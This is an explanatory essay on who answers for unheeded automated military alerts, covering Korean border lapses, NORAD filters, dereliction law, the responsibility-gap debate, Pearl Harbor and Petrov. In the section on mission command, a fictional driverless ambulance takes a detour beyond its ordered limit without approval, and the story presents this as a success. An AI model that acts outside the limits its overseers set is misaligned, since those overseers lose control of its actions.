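# Accountability for reporting and acting on automated military alerts

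## How an automated alert travels from sensor to decision

An automated military alert is a signal from a radar, camera, fence sensor or computer program that something its operators set it to detect may be present. Armed forces depend on these signals because no crew can watch a coastline, a continent's airspace or a computer network day and night without missing things. An alert protects people only if someone acts on it or passes it to someone who can. Sometimes one soldier in a guard post is enough, but missile warning takes people in several commands and two countries. Each person's position in this chain determines what they must do (responsibility), what they may order (authority) and what they have to answer for afterwards (accountability).

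The first person to receive an alert is usually a watchstander, meaning whoever is on duty to monitor the system. Watchstanders work in shifts under a supervisor, typically in an operations centre that combines data from several sensors. The centre answers to a commander, who may be asleep or hundreds of kilometres away when the alert comes.

### The main kinds of system

Missile warning has the longest chain. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars track the missile's path. In the United States, the data go to the Missile Warning Center inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, which American and Canadian personnel staff around the clock, according to U.S. Space Forces – Space's *Missile Warning Center*. Shafran (2026) writes in *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* that the watch inside the mountain has been unbroken since 1966.

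Air-defence radars scan for aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. Two control centres, one for the eastern and one for the western United States, merge sensor data into a single air picture. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Operating Procedures-Battle Control Center (BCC)* (2020), the control centres send this picture to an air operations centre and to the command centre of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack on North America.

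Borders and coasts have cameras, thermal imagers and fence sensors. Several of the cases below come from South Korea, whose Joint Chiefs of Staff have published minute-by-minute findings about their own lapses. On ships, alarms warn the bridge crew of machinery faults and the risk of collision or grounding. The detailed public rules for these alarms are civilian and come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency.

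Network monitoring is the newest source of automated military alerts. In the US Department of Defense, 24 cybersecurity service providers detect intrusions and malicious software for the department's components. They recorded 12,077 incidents from 2015 through 2021, according to *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

### From detection to closure

Every alert begins when a sensor picks up a physical or digital trace, such as a radar echo, a patch of heat or an odd pattern of traffic. Most traces are harmless, so each system has a threshold for how strong a signal must be to raise an alert. After a Chinese balloon crossed North America in early 2023, NORAD's commander, General Glen VanHerck, said that his radars use "velocity gates" to filter out slow objects, and that they also filter by size and altitude (FlightGlobal). He added that a radar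 with no lower speed limit would show crews far more information (DefenseScoop). NORAD then adjusted some of the gates, and crews began to see objects that the filters had hidden. American officials said this partly explained the sudden run of sightings that followed.

An alert threshold can produce both false alarms, which are alerts with no real threat behind them, and misses, which are real threats that raise no alert. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and because real attacks are rare, most alerts from a sensitive system may be false. According to Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (2026), US Strategic Command in 2011 required warning of an attack on North America to be unambiguous, since a president might act on it. For shorter-range missiles in a war theatre, it put speed first and accepted more false reports, because troops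 there had little time to take cover. The command also acknowledged in the instruction that no setting can remove spurious reports altogether.

Classification separates threats from everything else the sensor has detected. Software does some of this work in many systems, but people still do much of it. In an American air-defence sector, surveillance and tracking technicians start and maintain a track for each object, and an identification technician checks it against a fixed matrix of criteria. The senior director and weapons director weigh the threat and the rules of engagement, and the weapons director talks to the pilots who make the interception. The Western Air Defense Sector described these posts in an account of a crew competition. A mission crew commander leads the crew.

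An operator also has to notice the alert. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes consoles that show one operator dozens of alerts, usually sorted by how far each reading departs from normal. The most unusual reading is not necessarily the most dangerous. The article also cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The destroyer's bridge displays showed which station controlled the steering, but the crew did not register this information.

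Acknowledgement records that a person has received an alert, but does not show that anyone acted on it. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) builds in this distinction. An unacknowledged alarm flashes and sounds, and once an officer acknowledges it, the noise stops but a steady light remains until the fault is gone. American missile-warning crews check for acknowledgement by voice. The crew that first detects a launch opens a conference call, reports, and polls the listeners one by one. If a listener does not answer, the crew announces "Nothing Heard", continues down the list and normally tries a separate direct line afterwards. Hayes notes that crews are instructed to expect silence from some users in a real event, when those users may have more urgent things to do.

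If nobody responds, a well-designed system escalates the alert to someone with more authority, either by a person's decision or automatically after a set time. Ships, for example, carry a bridge watch alarm that first alerts the officer of the watch and, if that officer does not respond, alerts the master or another qualified officer, according to the Hong Kong Marine Department. Under the IMO standard, a warning that nobody acknowledges within five minutes must either repeat or be raised to a higher-priority alarm. These rules illustrate escalation but are not a settled model. IMPA (2026), the international association of maritime pilots, reported that an IMO sub-committee had rejected the current bridge approach while drafting a standard for engine rooms.

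Someone must then assess whether the alert is real. For a missile attack on North America, the United States looks for confirmation from two physically different kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radar. In other settings, staff may replay a video or send a patrol to look. Automation bias, which is over-reliance on an automated aid, can do harm at this stage. People may miss what the aid does not flag, or follow it when it is wrong. A guard who looks at the screen only when a bell rings is at risk of the first error.

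The watchstander reports the assessment to people who can decide what to do, and often has no further role. A radar crew at Beale Air Force Base in California had 60 seconds from first detection to send its analysis to the Missile Warning Center, according to Air Combat Command's *Demonstration of a mock missile detection sequence*, a caption to a 2011 photograph. Staff at a neighbouring unit in Cheyenne Mountain correlate and relay the sensor data but make no decisions from them, according to U.S. Space Force's *Cheyenne Mountain Systems Center*. To prevent accidental transmission, the 2011 instruction required operators in theatre warning to take two separate actions before sending a missile message in peacetime. A site commander could reduce this to a single action in a crisis.

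Whoever has authority over the response makes the decision. On a border, that may be a battalion commander who sends troops. In 2011, the commander of NORAD was responsible for assessing any attack on North America, and regional commanders for assessing attacks on forces in their own areas. Strategic Command took over if a regional command could not make the assessment. The decision-maker may warn people in danger, act against the threat, or judge that neither is needed.

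Somebody should also log the alert and close it. The IMO standard calls for a history list showing when each alert arose, was acknowledged and ended. American air-defence centres keep logbooks and record voice and data. Without such times, nobody can reconstruct who knew what and when. GAO found that 91 percent of the Defense Department's cyber incident reports from 2015 through 2021 did not say when the incident was discovered, so the department could not tell whether its providers had reported on time.

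### Four different failures

When an intruder or a drone gets through, it matters which of these steps went wrong, but in public debate people often treat four different failures as one.

Sometimes a threat triggers no alert. In November 2020 a North Korean man who called himself a former gymnast jumped the border fence into the South. Sensors installed in 2015 should have alerted the guards when he pressed the fence down, but loose screws had stopped them working, as BBC's *North Korea defectors* recounts. South Korean guards took 14 hours to detect him, according to KPBS's *North Korea Defector Swims To South, Evading Border Guards For 6 Hours* (2021). Because the fence sent no alert for a watchstander to neglect, the fault lay earlier, with the people who chose, installed and inspected the sensors. A filter such as NORAD's velocity gates can have the same effect. If it removes a radar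 echo before the crew can see it, the question of responsibility shifts to whoever set the filter.

Operators may also see a threat on the screen and take it for something harmless. On 19 July 2024 a drone from Yemen hit an apartment building in Tel Aviv and killed a civilian. In *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack*, Lappin and Binnie report an Israeli Air Force official's account that the system had detected the drone a few minutes before it reached the city, but an operator classed it as no threat. The air force relied on operators rather than automatic classification to read the radar data and discount birds, clouds and friendly aircraft. The drone came from the west, the usual direction of civilian traffic, and another threat approached from the east at about the same time. This makes the mistake easier to understand, but the official conceded that the drone flew much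 lower than an airliner and that the air force had foreseen an attack from the west. In September 2025 another drone from Yemen struck Ramon Airport in southern Israel. According to The Jerusalem Post, preliminary findings were again that the air force's systems had detected the drone but nobody had identified it as hostile, so the warning and interception systems were not activated.

In other cases the system raises an alert and nobody reports it. On 16 February 2021 a North Korean man swam ashore in South Korea at about 1:05 a.m. Coastal cameras recorded him five times in the next half hour and set off two alarms. One soldier was adjusting the surveillance system and took the first alarm for an error, and another missed the second because of a work call, KPBS reported. Cameras further inland then recorded the man three more times without setting off an alarm, and nobody noticed, according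 to The Korea Times' *North Korean man caught on CCTV cameras 10 times* (2021). The failure to notice him on the inland cameras would fit automation bias, though the published findings do not establish it.

On 1 January 2022 a man climbed the fence heading north. The Defence Ministry thought he was probably the former gymnast, according to The Independent's *S. Korea military apologizes for defector's border crossing* (2022). This time an alarm sounded. Six soldiers went to the fence, found no damage and reported nothing abnormal. The unit replayed its camera footage, but the server clock was about four minutes off, so the reviewers watched the wrong part. According to Yang's *This Man Was Able to Defect to North Korea*, the chief of the battalion's control room then closed the matter himself and told neither the battalion commander nor higher headquarters.

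Networks show the same weakness on a larger scale. GAO found no evidence that providers had notified the appropriate leaders of an estimated 47 percent of incidents from 2015 through 2020, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. Some notifications may have gone unrecorded. Evidence of notification existed for about 81 percent of incidents where the provider had determined the effect on operations, compared with about 40 percent where it had not. No organisation was clearly responsible for checking that leaders were notified, but according to GAO the department has since closed that gap.

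Finally, a report can arrive and still lead to no action, the wrong action, or a late response. A thermal imager picked up the northbound man at 9:17 that evening, and this time the battalion commander knew. The commander mistook the man for a defector coming south, which delayed the response, and about ninety minutes later the man crossed into North Korea. The response to the swimmer was also slow. Guards identified him at 4:16 a.m., but according to Yang in *Swimmer's Defection Spotted 10 Times but Missed 8 Times*, the news reached key departments through the rapid alert network only 31 minutes later, and the division commander heard after 34 minutes. Troops caught the swimmer at 7:27.

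Only the last three kinds (misclassification, failure to report and failure to act) can breach a duty that someone held when the alert came. Even then, the person on watch may not be the one most at fault, because someone else left the clock wrong.

### Why a chain of careful people loses alerts

Suppose that a true alert must pass through five people in turn, and that each of them passes on 95 percent of the true alerts they receive. The chance that it reaches the end is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times:

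0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If true alerts pass through five people in turn, and each person passes on 95% of those they receive, nearly a quarter are lost. In general, if each of *n* people passes on a share *p*, the share delivered is *p* to the power *n*. The figures here are illustrative and were not measured in any real unit.

| People in the chain | Each passes on 90% | Each passes on 95% | Each passes on 99% |
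|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

One very unreliable person in the chain loses more alerts than several slightly unreliable ones. If four people each pass on 95 percent of the true alerts they receive and a fifth passes on only half, about 41 percent get through all five.

The multiplication assumes independence, meaning that one person's lapse doesn't change the chance of another's. If everyone loses the same faint or confusing alerts instead, the lapses overlap and as many as 95 percent of alerts could get through. If no two people ever lose the same alert, each removes a different 5 percent and only 75 percent get through. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for a chain of this kind, provided that the 95 percent holds for each person. In practice it may not hold. At the Korean fence in 2022,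 the patrol had reported nothing abnormal and the wrong footage had been replayed before the control-room chief closed the alert, and both probably made closing it seem reasonable.

Delays also add up. If five people in a chain each take a minute, they use up five minutes, possibly more warning time than Tel Aviv had. This is one reason theatre missile warning uses a conference call. The crew that detects a launch speaks to the regional commands and the Missile Warning Center at the same time, so no intermediary can lose or delay the first report.

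## What responsibility, authority and accountability mean for an alert

When people ask who was responsible for an unanswered alert, they may mean responsibility, authority or accountability, which armed forces assign separately. Responsibility is the duty to do a particular task, such as checking or reporting an alert. Authority is the recognised power to order an action, such as sounding an alarm or opening fire. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. One person can hold all three, but on a night watch different people often hold them.

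### An invented night shift

In a hypothetical example, a small base has a radar that detects drones. A private must watch the screen and phone the duty officer, a captain, about every alert. Only the captain may sound the base alarm. A colonel commands the base. At 2:10 a.m., while the colonel is asleep, the radar raises an alert. The private phones the captain, who has gone to look at a broken generator and left the phone on a desk. The private tries twice more. At 2:16 a drone hits a barracks full of sleeping soldiers.

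The private was responsible for watching and phoning, and did both. The alarm button may have been within reach, but the private had no authority to press it. The captain had that authority but did not know there was a reason to use it. The colonel was asleep throughout but is still accountable, and will have to explain to a general why nobody warned the barracks.

Small changes to the story change who failed and how. If the private sees the alert and goes back to watching a film, the private has neglected a responsibility. If the captain answers the phone and judges the alert false, the captain has used the authority but made the wrong decision, perhaps for good reasons. If someone had told the colonel a week earlier that duty officers often leave their phones behind, the colonel would find the failure much harder to explain, even though the events of the night would be the same.

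The private is accountable for watching the screen, the captain for the decision and for being within reach, and the colonel for the whole arrangement. Being accountable does not necessarily mean deserving blame, since an inquiry may hear the colonel's account and find no fault in it. Philosophers often use "responsibility" to mean blameworthiness after the event, which is its meaning in the debate about automation below.

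The US Navy treats a mismatch between the three as a danger in itself. Its *Charge of Command*, quoted on the USS Kitty Hawk Veterans Association's page *USS Kitty Hawk Commanding Officers*, requires a commanding officer's authority to be commensurate with his or her responsibility and accountability. The private on the night shift lacks this balance and may well take the blame for an outcome that only the captain could have changed.

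### How armed forces assign them

Most responsibilities are assigned in writing before the watch begins. A standing order sets out what the person on duty must do in a given situation, and it stays in force until someone cancels it. A watch bill is a roster that names the person assigned to each post for each period of duty. With both documents, an investigator can work out who should have been watching the screen at 2:10 a.m. and what that person should have done next.

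The more useful orders leave little to interpretation. A US Navy training text, Navy Advancement's *Watch Standing*, lists the duties of the petty officer of the watch, who assists the officer running the ship's watch. One is to notify that officer if the barometer changes by 0.04 inch or more within an hour, so the petty officer does not have to decide whether a storm is coming. If the ship has also posted a quartermaster of the watch, the duty passes to the quartermaster so that only one person holds it.

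Rules also differ in legal force. In the U.S. Navy's organisation manual, *OPNAVINST 3120.32D*, the rules in upper-case italics are general orders, and a sailor who breaks one can face criminal punishment. For breaches of the other provisions, the manual recommends timely disciplinary or administrative action.

An earlier edition of the same manual, which Navy Advancement quotes, advises delegating authority to the lowest competent level that fits the subordinate's responsibility. On the night shift, the colonel could have authorised the private to sound the alarm whenever the captain failed to answer within a minute. The U.S. Army's command regulation, *AR 600-20*, covers who assumes command while a commander is temporarily absent. A base needs a similar rule for its alarm, because the person authorised to sound it can be out of reach while the commander is still formally present.

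A commander who delegates a task still answers for how it turns out. According to a 2017 book from NDU Press, the US National Defense University's publisher, commanders "retain comprehensive responsibility" for the conduct and effectiveness of their forces. Responsibility here includes accountability. Without this rule, a colonel could avoid accountability for a task by handing it to a captain. The drawback is that commanders sometimes answer for events they neither saw nor caused.

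### Dereliction of duty

In the US armed forces, the natural criminal charge for ignoring an alarm is dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. According to the Department of Defense's *Punitive Articles*, prosecutors must prove three elements:

1. The accused had certain duties.
2. The accused knew of them, or reasonably should have known.
3. The accused was derelict in performing them, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

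The duty can come from a treaty, statute, regulation, lawful order, standard operating procedure or custom of the service. Neglect means taking less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same or similar circumstances. Culpable inefficiency is inefficiency without a reasonable or just excuse. Ineptitude is not an offence. The department gives the example of a recruit who tries earnestly in rifle training and still fails to qualify.

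Defence lawyers have disputed whether negligence alone should be enough to convict someone of dereliction of duty. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces settled the question in *United States v. Blanks* (2018), holding that it is enough and noting that military law had recognised negligent dereliction since the Uniform Code of Military Justice began.

These rules distinguish fairly well between the possible culprits on the night shift. A private who mutes the radar in order to sleep is wilfully derelict. One who sees the alert, assumes it is a bird and does not phone has probably been negligent, because the order was to phone about every alert. The defence could reply that birds had already set off thirty alerts that night and that a prudent person would have stopped phoning too, and a court would have to weigh that. A private who studied the screen carefully but misread it for lack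 of skill is inept and commits no offence, so the inquiry should examine whoever assigned an untrained soldier to the post.

In the original story, the private did everything the order required and had no duty to sound the alarm. The captain is more open to a charge, because leaving the phone on a desk looks like neglect if the duty officer had to stay within reach of it. If the captain had left the watch without permission, Article 86, on unauthorised absence, would also apply, with up to three months' confinement. A case against the colonel would need a regulation, order or custom that required someone to stand in for the captain.

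The maximum punishment for dereliction depends on the accused's state of mind and the resulting harm. If someone dies or suffers grievous injury, prosecutors must prove that the dereliction led to the harm, but not that the accused intended it.

| | No death or grievous injury | Death or grievous injury |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect or culpable inefficiency | 3 months' confinement, loss of two-thirds of pay for 3 months | 18 months' confinement, bad-conduct discharge |
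| Wilful | 6 months' confinement, bad-conduct discharge | 2 years' confinement, dishonourable discharge |

How a commander issues and words a rule affects what prosecutors must prove. If the duty to report alerts is in a lawful general order, ignorance of it is no defence, and a breach can bring two years' confinement. If the duty is in an ordinary order and the charge is disobedience, prosecutors must prove that the accused actually knew of the order. A regulation that offers only general guidance, such as "Operators should remain vigilant", may not be enforceable as a general order. "Phone the duty officer within one minute of every alert" is easier for a court to apply because it specifies an action and a deadline.

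Vague assignment can also defeat the charge at its first element, that the accused had a duty. If the order makes "the watch" responsible for the radar and three soldiers stand the watch, each can leave the alert to the others. Unless custom settles which of them should have phoned, a prosecutor may be unable to show that any one of them had the duty.

Command responsibility in international law is a separate matter. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally liable for international crimes, such as war crimes, committed by forces under his or her effective control. This applies if the commander knew of the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution. A private who overlooks a drone on a screen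 commits no war crime, so the colonel has no subordinate's crime to answer for. The colonel's accountability for the barracks comes from national law and the chain of command.

### Whether automation leaves nobody to blame

Courts and inquiries assume that somebody knew enough, and could do enough, to be at fault. Two philosophers have argued that some machines undermine this assumption. Applied to alerts, their argument runs as follows:

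1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. People who operate an opaque system that learns lack both the knowledge and the control.
3. Nobody else has them either, and a machine cannot bear blame.
4. So there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.

Matthias (2004) named the argument in *The responsibility gap*. In his account, an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it specifies how the machine will behave. If the machine keeps learning in use, any manual becomes out of date. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so even its makers can only run test cases and watch the results. A system that learns by trial and error must make some errors to improve. Matthias added that people cannot supervise a machine that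 has better information than they do or works too fast for them, and counted radar-based flight control among his examples.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the buyers of its limits, and they cannot foresee what a learning machine will choose. The commanding officer ordered it into action, but those orders did not determine its choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. In another of his examples, much closer to an alert, a fighter pilot relies on software that marks objects on a display as friend or foe. Sparrow asked whether we can still hold the pilot responsible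 if the marking is wrong.

The requirement of knowledge and control is broadly right, but too strict as stated. Article 92 also covers people who should have known their duties, and its test for negligence is what a prudent person would have done. Most people judge each other in a similar way. An officer who puts a radar into service without asking how often it misses drones is at fault for not knowing.

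Whether operators lack knowledge and control depends on the equipment and on what they have to do with it. Many fence sensors and radar filters follow fixed settings, so Matthias's point about learning does not apply to them. NORAD's staff could adjust their velocity gates in 2023 because the gates were settings that people had chosen. Even with a learning system, the private can phone the captain without knowing why the system raised an alert. Matthias's argument is strongest when the system fails to raise an alert it should have raised, because the private then has nothing to report.

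The claim that nobody else has the knowledge or the control is the weakest part of the argument. Long before 2:10 a.m., people chose the radar, set its threshold, and decided that one private and one captain were enough. Suppose trials had shown that the radar detected 98 of every 100 drones. The officer who accepted that setting could not have known which drones the radar would miss, but could have expected it to miss about two in every hundred. The officer could also have changed the threshold or posted a lookout.

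Matthias foresaw this reply and rejected it. He wrote that knowing how often a machine performs well does not rule out a particular error, and so does not help to decide who is responsible for it. He is right that the officer did not choose to miss this drone, but anyone who sets a threshold is choosing an error rate and can fairly be asked to answer for that choice. Matthias's own example of lung-cancer software supports this point. Its makers had tuned it to miss very few cancers, which meant more false alarms, and he judged that the programmer had chosen correctly. That judgment makes sense only if the programmer had enough knowledge and control to choose well or badly. Matthias holds that society as a whole accepts the remaining risk, but on a military base a particular officer usually accepts it.

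Sparrow granted that an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk of stray shells, and he treated the autonomous weapons of 2007 the same way. His objection applies only to machines that truly choose their own targets. A radar that only raises alerts does not choose targets, so his argument applies less well to alerts than to weapons.

The reply still leaves some cases open. If a system keeps learning after its trials, its error rate may change from the one the officer approved, and the officer won't know the new rate unless someone tests the system again. Knowledge and control may also belong to different people. If an engineer knew the error rate but not the staffing, and the colonel who controlled the staffing didn't know the error rate, nobody had enough of both. The way people divided the work created this gap, and they can close it.

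Another answer is to assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a conflict. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees beforehand to accept responsibility for what an autonomous device does. This guarantees that someone will have to answer for the device's actions, but it is less clear that blaming that person would be fair, because signing gives them no more knowledge of the machine or control over it.

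### The nearest human

The public usually finds someone to blame for an accident with an automated system, often whoever was at the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this pattern after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they had limited control over, and the technology keeps its reputation. Her cases are civilian, but misleading instruments and alarms were central to two of them.

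One case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. The automatic system had the correct information and had already used it to shut the reactor down. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines nevertheless blamed the accident on human error.

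The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning began again. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

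Part of Elish's explanation applies directly to alerts. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, by that standard only the pilot can have failed. A radar's makers could similarly argue that their product did its job once it sounded an alert. Any later loss would then count as human error, no matter how many false alarms came before or how poor the display was.

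Elish acknowledges that the operators' actions made the Three Mile Island accident worse. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer. The public did not hear of the accidents until nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident. She studied a few chosen cases, mostly through the American press, which cannot establish how common the pattern is. She also studied public perceptions of blame, not court judgments.

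Operators may feel less accountable than the public thinks they are. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do through it. She thought the danger was greater when users treat the interface as a legitimate authority. If she and Elish are both right, the private may leave a decision to the radar and then be blamed for it.

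### Founding accountability on command

Many proposals for keeping people accountable for military machines rely on "meaningful human control". Under one broad definition, an operator directly oversees the machine and can intervene. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) regard this as the wrong foundation because an enemy can jam the link between operator and machine, and some decisions come too fast for a person to review. Sparrow predicted the same pressures in 2007 and thought they would push people out of the decision. He took this as a reason not to deploy autonomous weapons, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want to attach accountability to command.

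Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out the method. They would give a machine its orders the same way. In their fictional example, an officer sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a driverless vehicle and tells it to report any change of route that adds more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 percent detour. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, but it takes the detour anyway. The officer approves the change partway along, and the soldier reaches surgery.

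This approach is attractive for alerts because the colonel could not watch the radar all night anyway. The colonel would state in advance which detections the software must always pass on, which it may filter out, and whom it must call if nobody responds. The colonel would then answer for those instructions, which an inquiry can read and judge.

Hepworth and colleagues go further and deny there is any accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment. That chain identifies people who can be made to explain themselves, but it does not show that each of them had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame, which was Matthias's question. Their example also leaves out the difficult case, since the vehicle exceeded its limit and the soldier survived. Had the soldier died on the detour, the officer would have had to answer for a choice outside the orders,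 which is the unfairness Sparrow described.

They also want accountability to rest on team-based controls at the level of the whole military unit. This is risky for an alert because, if the whole base is accountable for the radar, the private can blame the captain, the captain can blame the colonel, and the colonel can blame the unit's procedures.

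## The duty to report an alert to a superior or another command

In the invented night shift, the private had to phone the captain about every alert. That order covers most of what a reporting duty must specify, including the triggering event (any alert), the recipient (the captain) and the channel (the phone). It also gives the private no discretion to dismiss doubtful alerts, so even a probable bird requires a call. It lacks a deadline and a backup contact in case the captain doesn't answer.

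### What the duty must specify

The duty to report works best if the watchstander can directly observe what triggers it, like the fall in the barometer that a US Navy petty officer must report. "Report hostile aircraft" sets a poor trigger because the watchstander must first decide whether an aircraft is hostile, whereas "Report any unidentified track that crosses this line" applies as soon as the track crosses.

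Alerts should be reported to a post that is staffed day and night, with a substitute. The reporting deadline needs a starting point as well as a length. If a unit has five minutes to report from the moment it identifies a drone, it can spend an hour identifying the drone and still be on time. The reporting channel determines how many people hear the report and whether a record survives. A phone call reaches one person, while a data network can reach every headquarters connected to it.

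The hardest part of a reporting order to write is how much discretion the watchstander has to decide whether an alert is real. The order can forbid the watchstander to filter alerts, let them attach an opinion, or let them drop an alert that seems false.

### Reporting everything or only what seems credible

A rule to report everything can quickly produce more reports than a headquarters can handle. South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff told parliament in January 2023 that their radars pick up thousands of tracks a day from airliners, birds and drones, according to Yang and Jang, in *Military Admits 'Comprehensive Failures' in Responding to North Korean Drones*. If a unit phoned its headquarters about 2,000 tracks a day and each call took a minute, each day's calls would take more than 33 hours. The headquarters would have to stop listening or appoint someone to filter the calls, which would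 only move the filtering up one level.

Acting on weak reports also causes problems. Asia Economy's *JCS Faces 'Misjudgment After Misjudgment' Over N. Korean Drone* recounts that the Joint Chiefs scrambled fighters on 27 and 28 December 2022, just after a real incursion by North Korean drones, against what proved to be birds and balloons. PBS reported that a county office also texted residents about new drones, which the military later identified as a flock of birds.

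A rule to report only alerts that seem credible lets the watchstander, the most junior person in the chain, stop an alert from going any further. That person usually knows the least about friendly flights, intelligence warnings and what other units are seeing. A superior can reject a false report but cannot correct a decision not to report, because nobody above the watchstander knows there was an alert to check.

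A simple calculation shows where the line should fall. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that a timely report would prevent, and *c* the cost of making the report, including any harm if it sets off the wrong response. A report is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

If the loss *L* is 10,000 times as great as the harm *c* of interrupting a staff officer, the watchstander should report anything with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being real. Few people can judge chances that small, and a private at a screen rarely knows *L* or *c*. The harm *c* also rises as reports pile up and recipients pay less attention to each. A commander who can see all of this is better placed to set the reporting threshold in advance.

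One workable compromise is to require watchstanders to report every alert in a defined class and include their opinion of it. A report such as "Unidentified track, heading south, probably birds" takes a few seconds. The watchstander contributes local knowledge, and someone with a wider view of the situation decides whether to drop the alert.

### Opana Point, 1941

On 7 December 1941 Privates Joseph Lockard and George Elliott were operating a mobile US Army radar at Opana Point, near the northern tip of Oahu, Hawaii. Their shift ended at 7:00 a.m., but the truck that would take them to breakfast was late, so they left the set on for Elliott to practise. At 7:02 they saw a contact more than 130 miles to the north, so large that Lockard first suspected a fault in the equipment.

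Elliott phoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, which plotted radar reports. Its plotters had left at 7:00. The switchboard operator found one officer still there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot on only his second turn of duty at the centre. Tyler believed American B-17 bombers were due from California. He had heard Hawaiian music on the radio during the night, and a friend had told him the station played it to guide bombers in. He told Lockard not to worry about it. The first bombs fell at about 7:55, more than half an hour later.

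Tyler's guess was reasonable, since a dozen B-17s were on their way and arrived during the attack. But the contact was much too large for a dozen aircraft. By most accounts, Lockard told Tyler that it was the biggest contact he had ever seen, but did not say that he thought it was fifty aircraft or more. If operators had been required to report an estimated number of aircraft, Tyler would have had a reason to doubt his guess.

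The two privates had reported promptly, and outside their scheduled hours. Their report went no further than Tyler, who had little training for the post and no staff. His superiors had not made clear what he could dismiss alone, but he could have phoned one of them. The joint congressional committee that investigated the attack placed the main fault higher in the command. In its 1946 report, it concluded that the radar information was useless because the Army's commander in Hawaii, Lieutenant General Walter Short, had not put his forces on an alert that matched the war warning he had received. The committee held that officers in a command properly alerted to war should presume that approaching aircraft are hostile.

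That presumption is part of a reporting duty because it determines what happens when the reporter is unsure. Under it, Tyler would have needed evidence that the aircraft were friendly before dropping the report. Half an hour's warning would probably not have saved the fleet, but crews could have manned guns and some fighters could have taken off.

### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the command centre near Moscow for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

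No Soviet inquiry into the night is public. The best records are Petrov's interviews from the 1990s onwards and the recollections of General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces. Petrov said he judged the alert false because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars showed nothing.

Whether Stanislav Petrov broke his reporting duty in 1983 depends on his orders, which nobody has published. He told the BBC in 2013 that his job was to register any launch and report it to the leadership. If his orders required him to pass on the computer's warning as it stood, he broke them by reporting a false alarm instead, but if they required his own assessment, he followed them. In either case he made a report, unlike the soldiers who ignored coastal alarms in South Korea in 2021. His superiors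 did reprimand him for failing to fill in the log, and he explained that he had had a phone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

The content of Petrov's report is more open to criticism than his decision to make one. He later put the chance that he was right at about even. If that was his view on the night, the word "malfunction" concealed how unsure he was, which was what his superiors most needed to know. He could have told them that the system showed five launches, that he thought it was wrong, and that radar would soon confirm or refute the warning. His defenders can answer that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, that tension was extreme, and that an uncertain report might have set off preparations that were hard to stop. That danger is part of *c*, the cost of a report, and in 1983 it may have been enormous.

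Petrov's success shows that a duty officer can know something relevant that the machine's warning does not reflect, but not that duty officers should generally be free to overrule a warning. An officer who acts on even odds will be wrong half the time, and Tyler had also used sensible background knowledge to explain away an alert. The two cases differ mostly in how much harm passing the alert on could have done. In Hawaii, a mistaken report would have disturbed some people's sleep and wasted some fuel on a Sunday morning.

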